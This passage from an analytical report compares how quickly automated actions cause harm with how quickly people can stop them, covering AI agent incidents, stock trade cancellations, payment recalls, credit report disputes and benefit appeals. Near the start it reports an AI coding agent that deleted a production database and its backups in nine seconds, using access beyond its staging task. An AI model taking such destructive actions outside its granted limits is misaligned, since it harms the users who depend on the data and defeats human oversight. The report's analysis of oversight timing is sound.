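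Australia may now set a deadline for such notices. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes an official recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which the government has accepted. The government also plans a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to notify it rapidly. A deadline that started when a company discovered an incident could have removed most of the 29 days or more between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would not have shortened the weeks before that, when OpenAI may not have known about the incident. To shorten those, a rule would have to cover how closely companies monitor their agents.

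### Time to harm and time to stop

PocketOS and the Medicare breach suggest a simple test for any review of an agent that is already acting. An organization can compare the fastest time in which the agent could do lasting harm with the time people would need to prevent it:

time to alert + time to decide + time to stop < fastest time to harm

If the left side is larger, even a very good reviewer will be too late to undo the action. The organization then has to require approval before the action, stop allowing the agent to take it, or keep its effects reversible for longer.

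| Situation | Time to lasting harm | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, with immediate deletion | 9 seconds | Up to 10 minutes |
| PocketOS, if the API had had a soft delete | 48 hours | Up to 10 minutes |
| Medicare portal | About an hour or less | 83 days until the email, 84 until the agency saw it |

The first row treats the deletion as lasting, which is how it looked to PocketOS at the time. The soft delete would have moved the point of no return for the data from nine seconds to 48 hours, about 19,000 times as long, without making anyone react faster. But the test needs a separate answer for each kind of harm, because a booking system stops working as soon as its data is hidden. The soft delete would have prevented the data loss but not the first minutes of disruption.

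Watching the agent closely would hardly have helped. A user would have had to notice the command, understand it and react within nine seconds, a fifth of the median turn in Claude Code. Because the deletion was a single request, the user may have had no way to interrupt it once the agent had sent it.

Average times to harm and to response are both misleading. Most of an agent's actions do no harm at any speed, so the average time to harm could look safe even if one command can delete everything. An alert that usually reaches someone in five minutes may take two days over a holiday. Services Australia checked its inbox daily, but OpenAI's email still waited a day and a half. It is safer to compare the fastest plausible harm with the slowest plausible response. An organization can measure that response time by staging a harmless incident at night or on a weekend.

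The time to harm is harder to estimate because it depends on everything the agent can reach, including things nobody meant to give it access to. Before April, PocketOS would probably have judged that an agent working in a staging environment couldn't harm live data. The estimate has to start from the passwords and tokens on the machine, whatever the agent's assigned task.

### Why incident reports can't give rates

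Public reports don't show how often agents cause harm that nobody can stop in time, because they include neither a count of harmful incidents nor a count of the occasions when one could have happened.

Successful undos are probably underreported, but so are harms that nobody has noticed, and it is hard to tell which gap is larger. The PocketOS incident became widely known because the founder posted about it, and a company that restores a deleted folder has little reason to do the same. The Medicare breach came to light only because OpenAI reviewed old runs.

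Existing reports can also be wrong. A count of headlines in mid-October would have included the Swedish television series. The same event can appear in several databases, and a report may be out of date within days. The OECD's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. It also lists real estate among the affected industries, though PocketOS's customers rent out cars. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, marks the summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat the information as its official view.

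Even a perfect list of incidents wouldn't show how often agents' actions go wrong without the total number of similar actions. Ten lost databases would be alarming if agents had deleted a thousand databases that year and much less so if they had deleted ten million. Anthropic's sample can't provide that total because it covers one company's models and counts tool calls of every kind. Mandatory reporting in Australia would improve the list of incidents but wouldn't show how many similar actions went well.

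Hosting companies can measure this better. A host with a 48-hour soft delete can record each scheduled deletion, whether it came from the dashboard or the API, and when the customer cancelled it, if they did. If nearly all cancellations came in the first hour, 48 hours would probably be long enough for most customers. If many came in the last few hours, other customers were probably missing the deadline.

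## Records of cancelled trades and recalled payments

Stock exchanges cancel mistaken trades under fixed deadlines, and after the crash of 6 May 2010 US regulators published the number of cancelled trades alongside the number of all trades. Incident reports about AI agents lack both fixed deadlines and totals of this kind. The software behind such trades has mostly followed fixed rules, but it places orders faster than anyone can review them.

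### Thirty minutes to dispute a trade

US exchanges call a trade "clearly erroneous" if its price is far enough from the market price. According to Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing* page, member firms have 30 minutes after the trade to submit a written complaint. An ordinary investor has to notice the mistake and get a broker to file within that half hour. A Nasdaq official generally decides within 30 minutes of receiving the complaint, and at the latest by the start of regular trading on the next trading day. Officials can also cancel trades without a complaint.

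The official compares the disputed price with a reference price, usually the price of the last sale before the trade. The gap required to cancel the trade depends on the price, the time of day and the number of stocks involved.

| Reference price or type of event | Gap in regular hours, for stocks without price bands | Gap before and after regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| $25 to $50 | 5% | 10% |
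| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

If a stock last sold at $40, a firm that buys it before the market opens can get the trade cancelled if it paid $44, but not if it paid $43.90. Cancellation depends on the price, so a firm that mistakenly buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000 at the market price normally has to keep them.

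Once Nasdaq has notified the other side of the trade, the firm can't withdraw its complaint without that side's agreement. Otherwise a firm could file a complaint, see how the price moved and then choose whether to keep the trade.

In regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., most trades can no longer be reviewed. Since 2013, exchanges have used price bands, which block trades too far from a stock's recent price. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved a rule that lets trades inside the bands stand, with few exceptions, mainly to give traders more certainty. The exchange NYSE Chicago wrote in a Federal Register filing, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Chicago, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022), that the bands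 could be considered "superior protection" because they stop bad trades before they happen.

The bands don't work if the price they start from is wrong. In one of NYSE Chicago's examples, a company replaces every ten shares with one, so a $5 stock should now trade at $50. If the first trade is still at $5, the bands run from $4.50 to $5.50 and prevent it from trading at $50. Exchanges can still cancel trades in such cases. According to its account in Markets Media, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also cancelled some trades on its own initiative after it failed to hold opening auctions for some stocks. The first trades in those stocks had no bands.

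Cancellation may soon matter more, because on 15 April 2026 the SEC approved trading at Nasdaq for 23 hours a day, five days a week (Federal Register, 2026), and the price bands cover only six and a half of those hours. A related Federal Register notice applies the clearly erroneous rules and a check on the prices of incoming orders to the new night session. A firm whose program trades at 2 a.m. will still need someone available to file a complaint within 30 minutes.

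### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US stock prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Some stocks fell much further. The best offer to buy shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, dropped from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Many firms that normally buy and sell all day had withdrawn, leaving only placeholder offers that nobody expected to be used, and automated sell orders executed at those prices.

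After the market closed, officials from the exchanges agreed on a common rule to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 percent away from the last price at or before 2:40. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, counts 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities. About 18,000 of these took place in the 20 minutes covered by the rule, which is about a quarter of one percent of the 7.3 million trades executed across the market in that period.

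Many trades at very low prices were not cancelled. The report's breakdown is clearest for exchange-traded funds (investment funds whose shares trade like stocks), which made up about 70 percent of the securities with cancelled trades.

| Price compared with 2:40 p.m. | Trades in exchange-traded funds | Result under the 60 percent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20% lower | 13,607 | Stood |
| 20 to 60% lower | 8,054 | Stood |
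| 60 to 100% lower | 11,080 | Cancelled |

For a mistake involving one or a few securities, exchanges typically set the threshold for cancelling trades at 10 to 20 percent. A 20 percent threshold would have cancelled another 8,054 trades in these funds alone. The sellers received about $73 million, between $30 million and $48 million less than the shares had been worth at 2:40. The range comes from applying the smallest and largest loss in each of the report's price groups. Someone who sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, but would not have at $16.50.

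Two pauses that day suggest a short hold can prevent some bad trades. At 2:45:28, the main exchange for stock-index futures stopped trading in its most important contract for five seconds, and the price rebounded afterward. NYSE slowed trading in any stock whose price moved too far, which probably explains why it had no trades to cancel. But some market participants thought the slowdown made matters worse by sending orders to other exchanges still trading at full speed. A hold at one exchange is less useful if the same order can go through at another.

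### Why most bad trades stand

In an invented example, a stock trades at $40 at 2:40 p.m. During the crash, a trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 and sells them six minutes later at $35, for a profit of $20,000. That evening the exchanges cancel the purchase, which was 62.5 percent below the earlier price, but not the sale, which was only 12.5 percent below it. The trader has now sold 1,000 shares that she doesn't own. Buying them at $40 to complete the sale costs her $5,000 more than she received. The cancellation has in effect moved $25,000 from her to the person who sold at $15.

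If a buyer has already resold her shares when her purchase is cancelled, cancelling her sale as well would protect her. But it would also take the shares from the next buyer, who may have sold them too.

Any cutoff for cancelling trades favors either those who bought during the fall or those who sold. In her Senate testimony, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, Mary Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chairman, pointed out that the buyers had accepted the risk of a market meltdown, and that those whose trades the exchanges cancelled got no reward for it. She was also concerned about investors whose automatic orders had sold their shares at prices far below the day's close.

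Traders who expect cancellations may also stop buying when the market most needs buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade press article on the regulators' final report, lists possible cancellations among the risks that firms weighed after their systems had shut down. The final report, as quoted in Benzinga's *SEC report lessons learned from the flash crash*, found that uncertainty about cancellations can affect firms' "willingness to provide liquidity" (their readiness to buy and sell). The firms described their own decisions afterwards, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the fall in prices this uncertainty caused.

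Exchanges responded by setting the threshold for cancelling trades in advance. Under rules in force from September 2010, the threshold for events involving 20 or more stocks is a price gap of 30 percent. Exchanges would have cancelled another 4,340 of the fund trades on 6 May under that rule. The threshold is still much higher than the one for a single stock, so the same bad price is harder to reverse when many other stocks are affected. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule from the body that oversees US brokers, explains that so many trades may be affected that "immediate finality is necessary" to keep the market orderly. Firms can't appeal decisions that FINRA makes jointly with exchanges.

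### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital was processing 212 small orders from customers when its order-routing software began sending millions of orders to the market. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, this led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own, and it lost more than $460 million.

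Knight's trades were plainly a mistake, but most were at prices too close to the market price to qualify for cancellation. NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30 percent. Knight's loss was about 7 percent of the combined value of its unwanted positions. The people on the other side of most of the trades had no reason to suspect a mistake.

The deadline was also too short for an error that lasted this long. NYSE Arca's *Rule 7.10*, as it stood in August 2011, gave firms 30 minutes after each trade to request a review. By the time the software stopped, the deadline had passed for every trade made in the first 15 minutes. The exchange could extend the deadline to an hour for extreme prices or act on its own initiative, but neither option would have helped with trades at ordinary prices.

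Knight had a chance to prevent the loss. The SEC found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Under the test for agents that are already acting, the time to alert was short enough, but the time to decide was too long.

### Cancelling, delaying and recalling payments

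US federal law generally lets consumers who send money abroad through a remittance provider cancel for a full refund within 30 minutes of payment. The right ends early if the recipient collects the money or it reaches their account, so a sender whose transfer arrives in two minutes has only that long to cancel. A provider can give every customer the full 30 minutes by waiting half an hour before sending the money, which makes the process hold-then-act review.

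British banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day, and many transfers arrive within seconds. Since October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order, if it needs that time to investigate. This doesn't help with fraud that the bank doesn't suspect. The bank has to cover interest and late fees that the delay causes the customer, so holding a legitimate payment can cost it money.

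After a payment has arrived, the sender's bank can only ask the recipient's bank to freeze and return what is left. A team at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center helps with these requests. In 2024 the team took up about 3,000 cases involving $848 million, and banks froze about $562 million, or 66 percent, down from 71 percent in 2023. Victims still have to recover the money after it is frozen.

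These percentages cover only cases that the team took up, and its procedure for large international transfers generally requires a report within 72 hours. They are a poor guide to the chance of recovery for someone who discovers a fraud after a month. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the center in 2024, about 30 times the amount frozen, although much of that money was sent in other ways, such as cryptocurrency. An annual rate also doesn't show how recovery falls with each day of delay, so it can't be used to estimate the halving time in the earlier illustration.

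### Why a trade is easier to cancel than a payment

On 6 May 2010, the exchanges could undo thousands of trades in one evening because the trades hadn't settled. Buyers and sellers had agreed on prices but hadn't yet swapped shares for money, which happens later through a central clearing organization, so undoing the trades themselves mostly meant correcting records. The main clearing organization for stocks delayed its end-of-day processing because of the cancellations, and all its members met their obligations the next morning.

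FINRA can cancel a series of trades made over several days if they all relied on the same badly wrong information about a security, but only those that haven't reached their settlement date. Money from a bank transfer, by contrast, may be available within seconds, and a thief can then send it to a second bank that has never dealt with the victim.

An exchange also knows which firms are on each side of a trade, and its members have agreed to accept its decisions. A bank that wants to recall a transfer may need help from a bank in another country, which may need its customer's consent or a court order. Even if that bank helps, the person who received the money may have used a false name.

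Traders can also tell from published price limits which trades they should not rely on. Someone who buys a $40 stock for $20 at night can expect the exchange to cancel the purchase, and can wait before selling the shares. A shop that receives an ordinary bank transfer has no comparable warning that the payment may be recalled, and may ship the goods the same day.

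## Records of credit report disputes

US law sets no deadline for disputing a wrong debt on a credit file, whereas a firm has only 30 minutes to dispute a stock trade. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives a credit bureau 30 days to review the debt, but only once someone disputes it, and by then the bureau may have reported it to several lenders. Much of the automation uses fixed rules rather than AI, but few review systems handle as many cases. In a letter to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), House subcommittee chairman Clyburn (2022) reported that people disputed about 112 million items in 2021 with the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion.

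### From refusal to result

When a lender refuses someone a mortgage because of an unpaid debt on their credit report, the U.S. Code requires the lender to tell the applicant, name the bureau that supplied the report, and explain that the applicant can dispute it. The lender must also say that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. If the applicant sends the bureau a dispute, the bureau passes it to the furnisher, the firm that supplied the data. The U.S. Code sets most of the deadlines for handling the dispute.

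| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The applicant asks for a free copy of the report | 60 days after the notice of refusal |
| The bureau passes the dispute to the furnisher | 5 business days after receiving it |
| The bureau finishes its investigation | 30 days after receiving the dispute, or up to 45 if the applicant sends relevant information during the 30 days |
| The bureau reports the result | 5 business days after finishing |
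| The applicant disputes the debt again | None; a new 30-day period begins |

The applicant may therefore wait about 37 days for an answer, or 52 with the extension. Sending a bank statement on day 25 could win the dispute but delay the result, so sending everything with the first letter is safer. A bureau can finish before the 30 days are up, and the law excuses it from some of the paperwork if it deletes the disputed item within three business days.

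If the furnisher can't confirm the debt, the bureau has to delete or correct it. An unresolved dispute therefore favors the person who complained, unlike in the experiment with law students, where unfinished checks counted as satisfied. The outcome depends heavily on what the furnisher sees, and the CFPB's *Reasonable Investigation of Consumer Reporting Disputes* (2022) addresses whether bureaus need to forward the documents that people attach. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises people to contact both the bureau and the furnisher.

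Someone who loses a dispute can add a statement to their file, and later reports must mark the debt as disputed. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words. The person can also dispute the debt again, but the bureau can end its investigation if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous, for example because it contains too little information.

This procedure does not require the bureau to hide the debt while it investigates, or the lender to keep the application open. Action comes before review, with one exception. Once a bureau receives proof that the Department of Veterans Affairs is liable for a veteran's medical debt, it must delete the debt without an investigation period.

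### Notice before a hiring decision

Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, an employer must give an applicant a copy of their background report and a description of their rights before rejecting them because of the report. This is a form of hold-then-act review because the applicant sees the report while they can still get the job.

But the law doesn't say how long the employer must wait. Primerus, a network of law firms, said in a 2015 magazine article that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opinion pointed to five business days. An applicant who finds a stranger's conviction in the report on a Monday and disputes it that day could lose the job the following Monday, more than three weeks before the bureau has to finish investigating. The early notice mainly helps people who can persuade the employer directly, perhaps with a court record that shows a different date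 of birth.

For certain transport jobs, an employer does not have to give the early notice if the applicant has dealt with the employer only by mail, phone or computer. The employer can reject the applicant first and tell them within three business days.

The U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes* sets a separate rule for criminal and court records that could keep someone from getting a job. The screening firm must either tell the applicant when it sends the record to the employer or keep strict procedures to ensure that the record is complete and up to date. A firm that chooses the second option should report a withdrawn charge as withdrawn.

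That rule doesn't cover reports to landlords, who, like lenders, only have to give notice after a refusal. Tenants can also face an extra step if the screening firm is a reseller, which gets its data from other bureaus. A reseller has five business days to work out whether it caused the error. If it did, it must correct the report within 20 days of hearing from the tenant. Otherwise it passes the dispute to the bureau, and the bureau's 30 days start only then.

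### Two years before a dispute

People can't dispute an error until they know about it. *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* (Sandler, 2021), a CFPB study, used quarterly snapshots of about five million anonymized credit records from one national bureau. It looked at accounts opened between 2012 and 2019 for dispute flags, codes showing that someone has disputed an account's data.

| Type of account | Share ever flagged | Average days on file before the flag | Average change in credit score after it |
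|---|---|---|---|
| Retail card | 0.5% | 741 | +6.2 points |
| General credit card | 2.1% | 767 | +3.2 points |
| Car loan | 0.75% | 856 | +6.3 points |
| Student loan | 0.81% | 1,026 | +13.4 points |

The third column gives the age of the account, but the error may be much newer. If a lender wrongly marks a payment as late in month 24 and the borrower disputes it in month 25, the account still counts as two years old. Other errors, such as a loan on the wrong person's file, are there from the start. If a car loan is on the wrong file, halving the investigation from 30 days to 15 would shorten the time the error stays there by less than 2 percent.

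Many people may discover an error only because a lender has refused them, in which case the first harm comes before the review begins. People who disputed a car loan, student loan or retail card were about twice as likely as others to have had a low credit score when they opened the account. One of Sandler's explanations is that lenders refuse such people more often, so they get more notices and check their reports more.

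A furnisher should remove or change the flag once the investigation is over, which generally means within 30 days. But flags often stayed much longer. It isn't clear how many of these investigations were late and how many had finished without anyone updating the flag.

Flags also miss many disputes, especially short ones. If someone disputes an account in mid-April and the furnisher settles the dispute in May, the June snapshot doesn't show it, so slow disputes are overrepresented. The flags don't cover errors in names and addresses, and the data excludes disputes that people sent only to other bureaus. Sandler also left out debts in collection, although people had disputed almost 5 percent of them, far more than any type of account in the table.

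A dispute flag also doesn't show what was wrong or who was right. About 13 percent of flagged student loans disappeared from the file within the next quarter, which suggests that some were errors, but student loans often disappear without any dispute. Scores rose slightly on average after the flag appeared, but a tenth of people gained more than 40 points and another tenth lost 30 or more.

The best-known error rates are old. The FTC reported in 2012 that 26 percent of people in a nationally representative sample found at least one potentially important error in their credit reports. Correcting the errors would have moved about 5 percent of the sample into a better score tier and probably given them a cheaper car loan. An industry-funded study with similar methods found somewhat lower error rates. In a 2021 Consumer Reports survey, which wasn't representative, about a third of participants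 found an error and 11 percent found one in their account information. The 5 percent figure is probably the most relevant to lending decisions, since many errors have little effect on a score.

### Thirty-two seconds per item

The bureaus' trade association, CDIA (2022), told New York legislators that bureaus resolve disputes quickly and often to the consumer's satisfaction. The figures the bureaus gave Clyburn's subcommittee make it doubtful that a person looks at most disputes.

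TransUnion had 171 people working on disputes and complaints in 2021, when consumers disputed 37.9 million items with it. That is about 222,000 items per worker. If people had handled all of them in a working year of 2,000 hours, each item would have received about 32 seconds:

2,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 222,000 items ≈ 32 seconds

The time per item is an average, and nobody measured how long staff spent on any one item. Some of the 171 workers may have had other duties, which would reduce the time available. But one letter often disputes several items. Equifax letters averaged about 2.6 items, and the same average at TransUnion would mean nearly a minute and a half per letter. TransUnion also referred 80 percent of disputes to furnishers, whose own staff may have spent time on them.

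The other two bureaus reported staff hours that work out to about 21 seconds per disputed item at Experian in 2021 and about 69 seconds at Equifax. But Experian also reported that staff spent an average of about seven minutes per dispute. At that rate, its staff hours would cover about 1.9 million disputes that year. Experian didn't report how many disputes it received, but Equifax, which had a similar number of disputed items, received nearly 14 million. If Experian's total was close to that, more than four in five of its disputes got no staff time. Software probably settles most disputes, and people spend several minutes on each of the rest.

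TransUnion's staff fell from 255 in 2019 to 171 in 2021, while the number of disputed items rose slightly. The company says it has since added staff but won't say how many (ProPublica, 2026).

| Result for items disputed in 2021 | Equifax | Experian | TransUnion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed without change | 53% | 35% | 51% |
| Disputed information updated | 42% | 48% | 26% |
| Disputed information deleted | 5% | 5% | 24% |
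| Only other information updated | Not reported | 12% | Not reported |

An update isn't necessarily a correction, since Experian told the subcommittee that an update might just add a recent payment. So if every deletion fixed an error, Equifax could have corrected anywhere from 5 to 47 percent of disputed items. Confirmation is also weak evidence that an item is right, since the furnisher may have only repeated what it reported before. Some disputes are surely baseless, but these figures don't show how many.

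The table leaves out disputes that the bureaus discarded without investigation. Between 2019 and 2021, they discarded at least 13.8 million submissions because they suspected that a third party had sent them without permission. The law doesn't require bureaus to investigate unauthorized third-party submissions, but the bureaus' warning signs included similar fonts, ink colors and wording, and envelopes of the same size and color. The CFPB had seen bureaus dismiss complaints for using the CFPB's own sample letters. The 30-day limit doesn't protect genuine disputes that bureaus discard this way.

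### Complaints to the regulator

People can also complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the bureau. The bureau has up to 60 days to give a final response. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) found that more than 93 percent of people complaining about the three bureaus said they had already tried to fix the problem with the company. Between 2019 and 2021, the bureaus received at least 22 times as many disputes as complaints. The share of complaints that end in relief, usually a change to the credit report, is therefore a poor guide to how ordinary disputes turn out.

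| Year | Complaints ending in relief, as reported by the bureaus |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Nearly 25% across the three bureaus |
| 2021 | Less than 2% across the three bureaus |
| 2022 | Most at TransUnion and nearly half at Experian; Equifax reported almost none, but its letters described many changes |
| 2024 | Nearly 20% at Experian |
| 2025 | Less than 1% at Experian; by October, about half the earlier rate at TransUnion; no similar fall at Equifax |

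The CFPB supplied the figures up to 2022. ProPublica calculated the later ones from CFPB data, probably for a different set of complaints, so the rows don't form a single series. Clyburn gives 4.1 percent for 2021, but relief fell sharply after 2019 and recovered in 2022 by any of these counts.

As the share of complaints ending in relief fell, the bureaus answered faster. By late 2020 they closed most complaints within a few days, too soon to have finished many investigations. They used form letters that referred the complaint to the ordinary dispute process or refused to answer because they suspected a third party was involved. The CFPB criticized these practices in January 2022, and the bureaus changed them during the year. In August 2022 nearly 64 percent of complaints took 30 days or more, and far more of them ended in relief. A fast response is therefore poor evidence that anyone has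 reviewed the case.

The bureaus have long argued that credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative information, flood the system with baseless complaints. A study they commissioned found that nearly half of complaints appeared to share wording. The CFPB tested the argument by comparing complaints from before and after the bureaus loosened their screens, counting only those that received an individual answer from staff who had worked in both periods. Under the strict screens, 14 percent ended in relief, compared with 56 percent under the looser ones. If the strict screens had mainly removed baseless complaints, the success rate should have been higher under them.

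This is good evidence against the screens, but the difference probably overstates their effect. The bureaus were under pressure from the CFPB by then, and the same staff may have become more willing to change a report. Still, nearly 24,000 people whose earlier complaints the bureaus had screened out got relief once the screens changed, though not always over the same information.

The result also depended on the bureau. In July 2022, thousands of people sent the same complaint and documents to all three bureaus. Experian reported relief in 29 percent of these complaints and TransUnion in 45 percent, while about 51 percent of Equifax's letters described a change. Some of this gap may be due to differences between the files, since a debt can appear at one bureau and not another.

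The argument over mass filing has resumed as complaints have increased. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. Experian told ProPublica that some credit repair firms mislead their customers and that it investigates every legitimate complaint. TransUnion said it now sends third-party complaints without enough documentation to an internal channel, where any relief would not appear in public data.

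More baseless complaints would lower the relief rate even if the bureaus treated valid complaints as before. But if Experian's complaints had doubled and all the extra ones had been baseless, its rate would have fallen only from 20 percent to about 10 percent. Its rate actually fell to less than 1 percent, which suggests that Experian also changed how it handled complaints that would once have succeeded, unless its complaints grew far faster than the total.

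ProPublica links the decline to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB. The agency froze investigations and dropped enforcement cases in 2025. Equifax, where relief held up, had agreed to a binding order days before the administration took office. It paid $15 million and promised to improve its dispute process under years of oversight. The timing supports ProPublica's explanation, but the comparison covers only three companies, and the order didn't specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB.

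Complaint data from 2026 will be harder to interpret. Early in the year the CFPB added notices warning people that bureaus might ignore their complaint if they hadn't first disputed the item directly. It announced further changes on 24 June, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026). Gerstner (2026) reported in *The CFPB Has New Rules for You to Make Complaints* that filing now takes more steps. If these steps deter credit repair firms, the relief rate could rise without any bureau correcting more errors. ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026) reported in September that the CFPB will stop publishing complaints in people's own words, which will make them harder for outsiders to judge.

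### One wrong debt and a house

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, wanted to buy a more accessible home for herself and her disabled father. Her credit report listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, and her score had fallen by about 85 points. She told ProPublica that there was "no way in the world" she could qualify for the purchase.

| Sheppard's attempt | Response |
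|---|---|
| Two disputes sent directly to the bureaus | The loan stays on her report |
| June 2025: a complaint through the CFPB | All three bureaus say they have verified that the debt is hers |
| December 2025: a certified letter, including a statement from the loan's account manager that she isn't responsible | TransUnion sends a postcard saying it believes the letter didn't come from her |
| January 2026: a lawsuit against all three bureaus | No response in court by the time ProPublica published her story |

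The error had lasted nearly a year by then. A bureau could meet every deadline and still leave someone with an error for that long, because each new dispute starts a new period and the law doesn't limit the total time. Sheppard already had the decisive evidence, so more time to investigate would hardly have helped.

Even one dispute period is too long for some renters. The CFPB quotes a parent whose application for a rental house failed because a bureau reported a criminal record in Georgia. The parent had no record in any state and got a police check to prove it, but the bureau said the dispute would take 30 days. The family had to leave their home sooner than that, so a correction on the last permitted day would have come too late. In the meantime, each new application risked another fee and another refusal. If the landlord had given notice before deciding, as employers must, the parent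 might have been able to show the police check while the house was still available.

When a correction comes, it restores the file and usually some or all of the lost credit score points. The next lender to request a report will see the right data, but the bureau doesn't have to notify earlier recipients unless the consumer asks and names them. Even then, it only has to notify those that received a report in the previous six months, or two years if the report was for employment. After a dispute as long as Sheppard's, a lender that saw the report at the beginning would fall outside the six-month limit.

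Some corrections don't last. Clyburn describes a woman whom lenders refused several times because Equifax and Experian had listed her as dead. Experian told her it had updated her file, but less than a year later another lender refused her for the same reason. By law, a bureau can put deleted information back only if the furnisher certifies that it is accurate and complete, and the bureau must tell the consumer within five business days of doing so. The consumer can then object, but a lender may already have seen the entry.

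Correcting the file also doesn't change a loan that someone has already accepted. Suppose a wrong debt raises the interest rate on a 30-year mortgage of $300,000 from 6.5 to 7 percent. The borrower pays about $100 more each month, even after the bureau deletes the debt. Refinancing at the lower rate would stop the extra payments, but the borrower would have to pay fees, and could get that rate only if rates haven't risen.

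## Appeals and inquiries over automated benefit decisions

For several public benefits, US law keeps payments going until the review is over if the recipient asks in time, whereas a disputed debt stays on a credit file while the bureau investigates. The benefits protection grew out of a 1970 Supreme Court ruling, and the Court refused to extend it in 1976. Both cases concerned decisions made by people rather than software.

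### Two cases about stopping payments first

In the late 1960s, New York City could end someone's welfare payments on seven days' notice. The recipient could send a written statement to a senior official but couldn't speak to that official, and the payments stopped as soon as the official agreed with the caseworker. A full hearing came only afterward. State rules required the hearing within 10 working days of the request and a decision within another 12, but the state didn't keep to these limits. Recipients who won got all the missed payments.

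In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get a hearing before the state stops their benefits. Back payments weren't enough, because stopping welfare during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court added that someone who has to concentrate on finding food and shelter is less able to fight the decision. The harm from a wrongful cutoff therefore grows during the review and makes the recipient less likely to win it.

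George Eldridge had received disability insurance since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health. It then collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him it planned to end his benefits, and invited him to send more evidence. He replied that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability, but his payments stopped after July. He could have asked for a hearing later, but he sued instead, arguing that the hearing should have come before the payments stopped.

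He lost. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints the Court's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which weighs three factors to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how much an additional safeguard would probably help;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work of the safeguard.

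The test resembles the earlier calculation of when to hold 10,000 decisions, but the Court put no numbers into it.

On the first factor, the Court considered the possible length of a wrongful loss important. The government conceded that a hearing decision took 10 to 11 months from the request. Claimants first had to go through a paper review called reconsideration, so more than a year could pass between the last payment and the hearing decision. The Court accepted that the hardship might be significant. It still expected a disabled worker to need the money less than a welfare recipient would, because disability insurance doesn't depend on being poor and a worker might have savings, family income or other benefits.

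The median disabled worker's family had only $940 in cash and other liquid assets in 1965. Back payments would not have restored the home that Eldridge lost to foreclosure. Justice William Brennan, who had written the *Goldberg* opinion, noted that loss in his dissent and added that creditors had repossessed the furniture, leaving the family to sleep in one bed.

The other two factors favored the government. Disability decisions rest mostly on doctors' written reports, so the Court thought a hearing would add little. It also expected that nearly everyone would request a hearing if payments continued until it was held, and that the government would recover little from those who lost.

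### Ten days to keep the payments

Someone in Eldridge's position today can keep receiving payments during an appeal. Under the Social Security Administration's *Continued benefits pending appeal of a medical cessation determination*, people the agency no longer considers disabled have been able to do this since January 1983. The payments can continue through reconsideration and the hearing before a judge. Federal rules provide similar protection for food aid and for Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes.

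| Program | Deadline to appeal | Deadline to keep payments or services | If the appeal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food aid (SNAP) | 90 days after the cut | Before the notice period ends | The household owes the extra benefits |
| Medicaid | Set by the state, up to 90 days after it mails the notice | Before the cut takes effect | The state may recover the cost |
| Social Security disability | 60 days after receiving the notice | 10 days after receiving the notice | The agency asks for the cash back, but not the cost of Medicare coverage |

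For food aid, the eCFR's *Notice of adverse action* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025) requires the state to give at least 10 days' notice, counted from the day it mails the notice. For Medicaid, the eCFR's *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries* also generally requires 10 days. In these programs, a recipient can easily appeal on time but miss the separate deadline for keeping benefits during the appeal.

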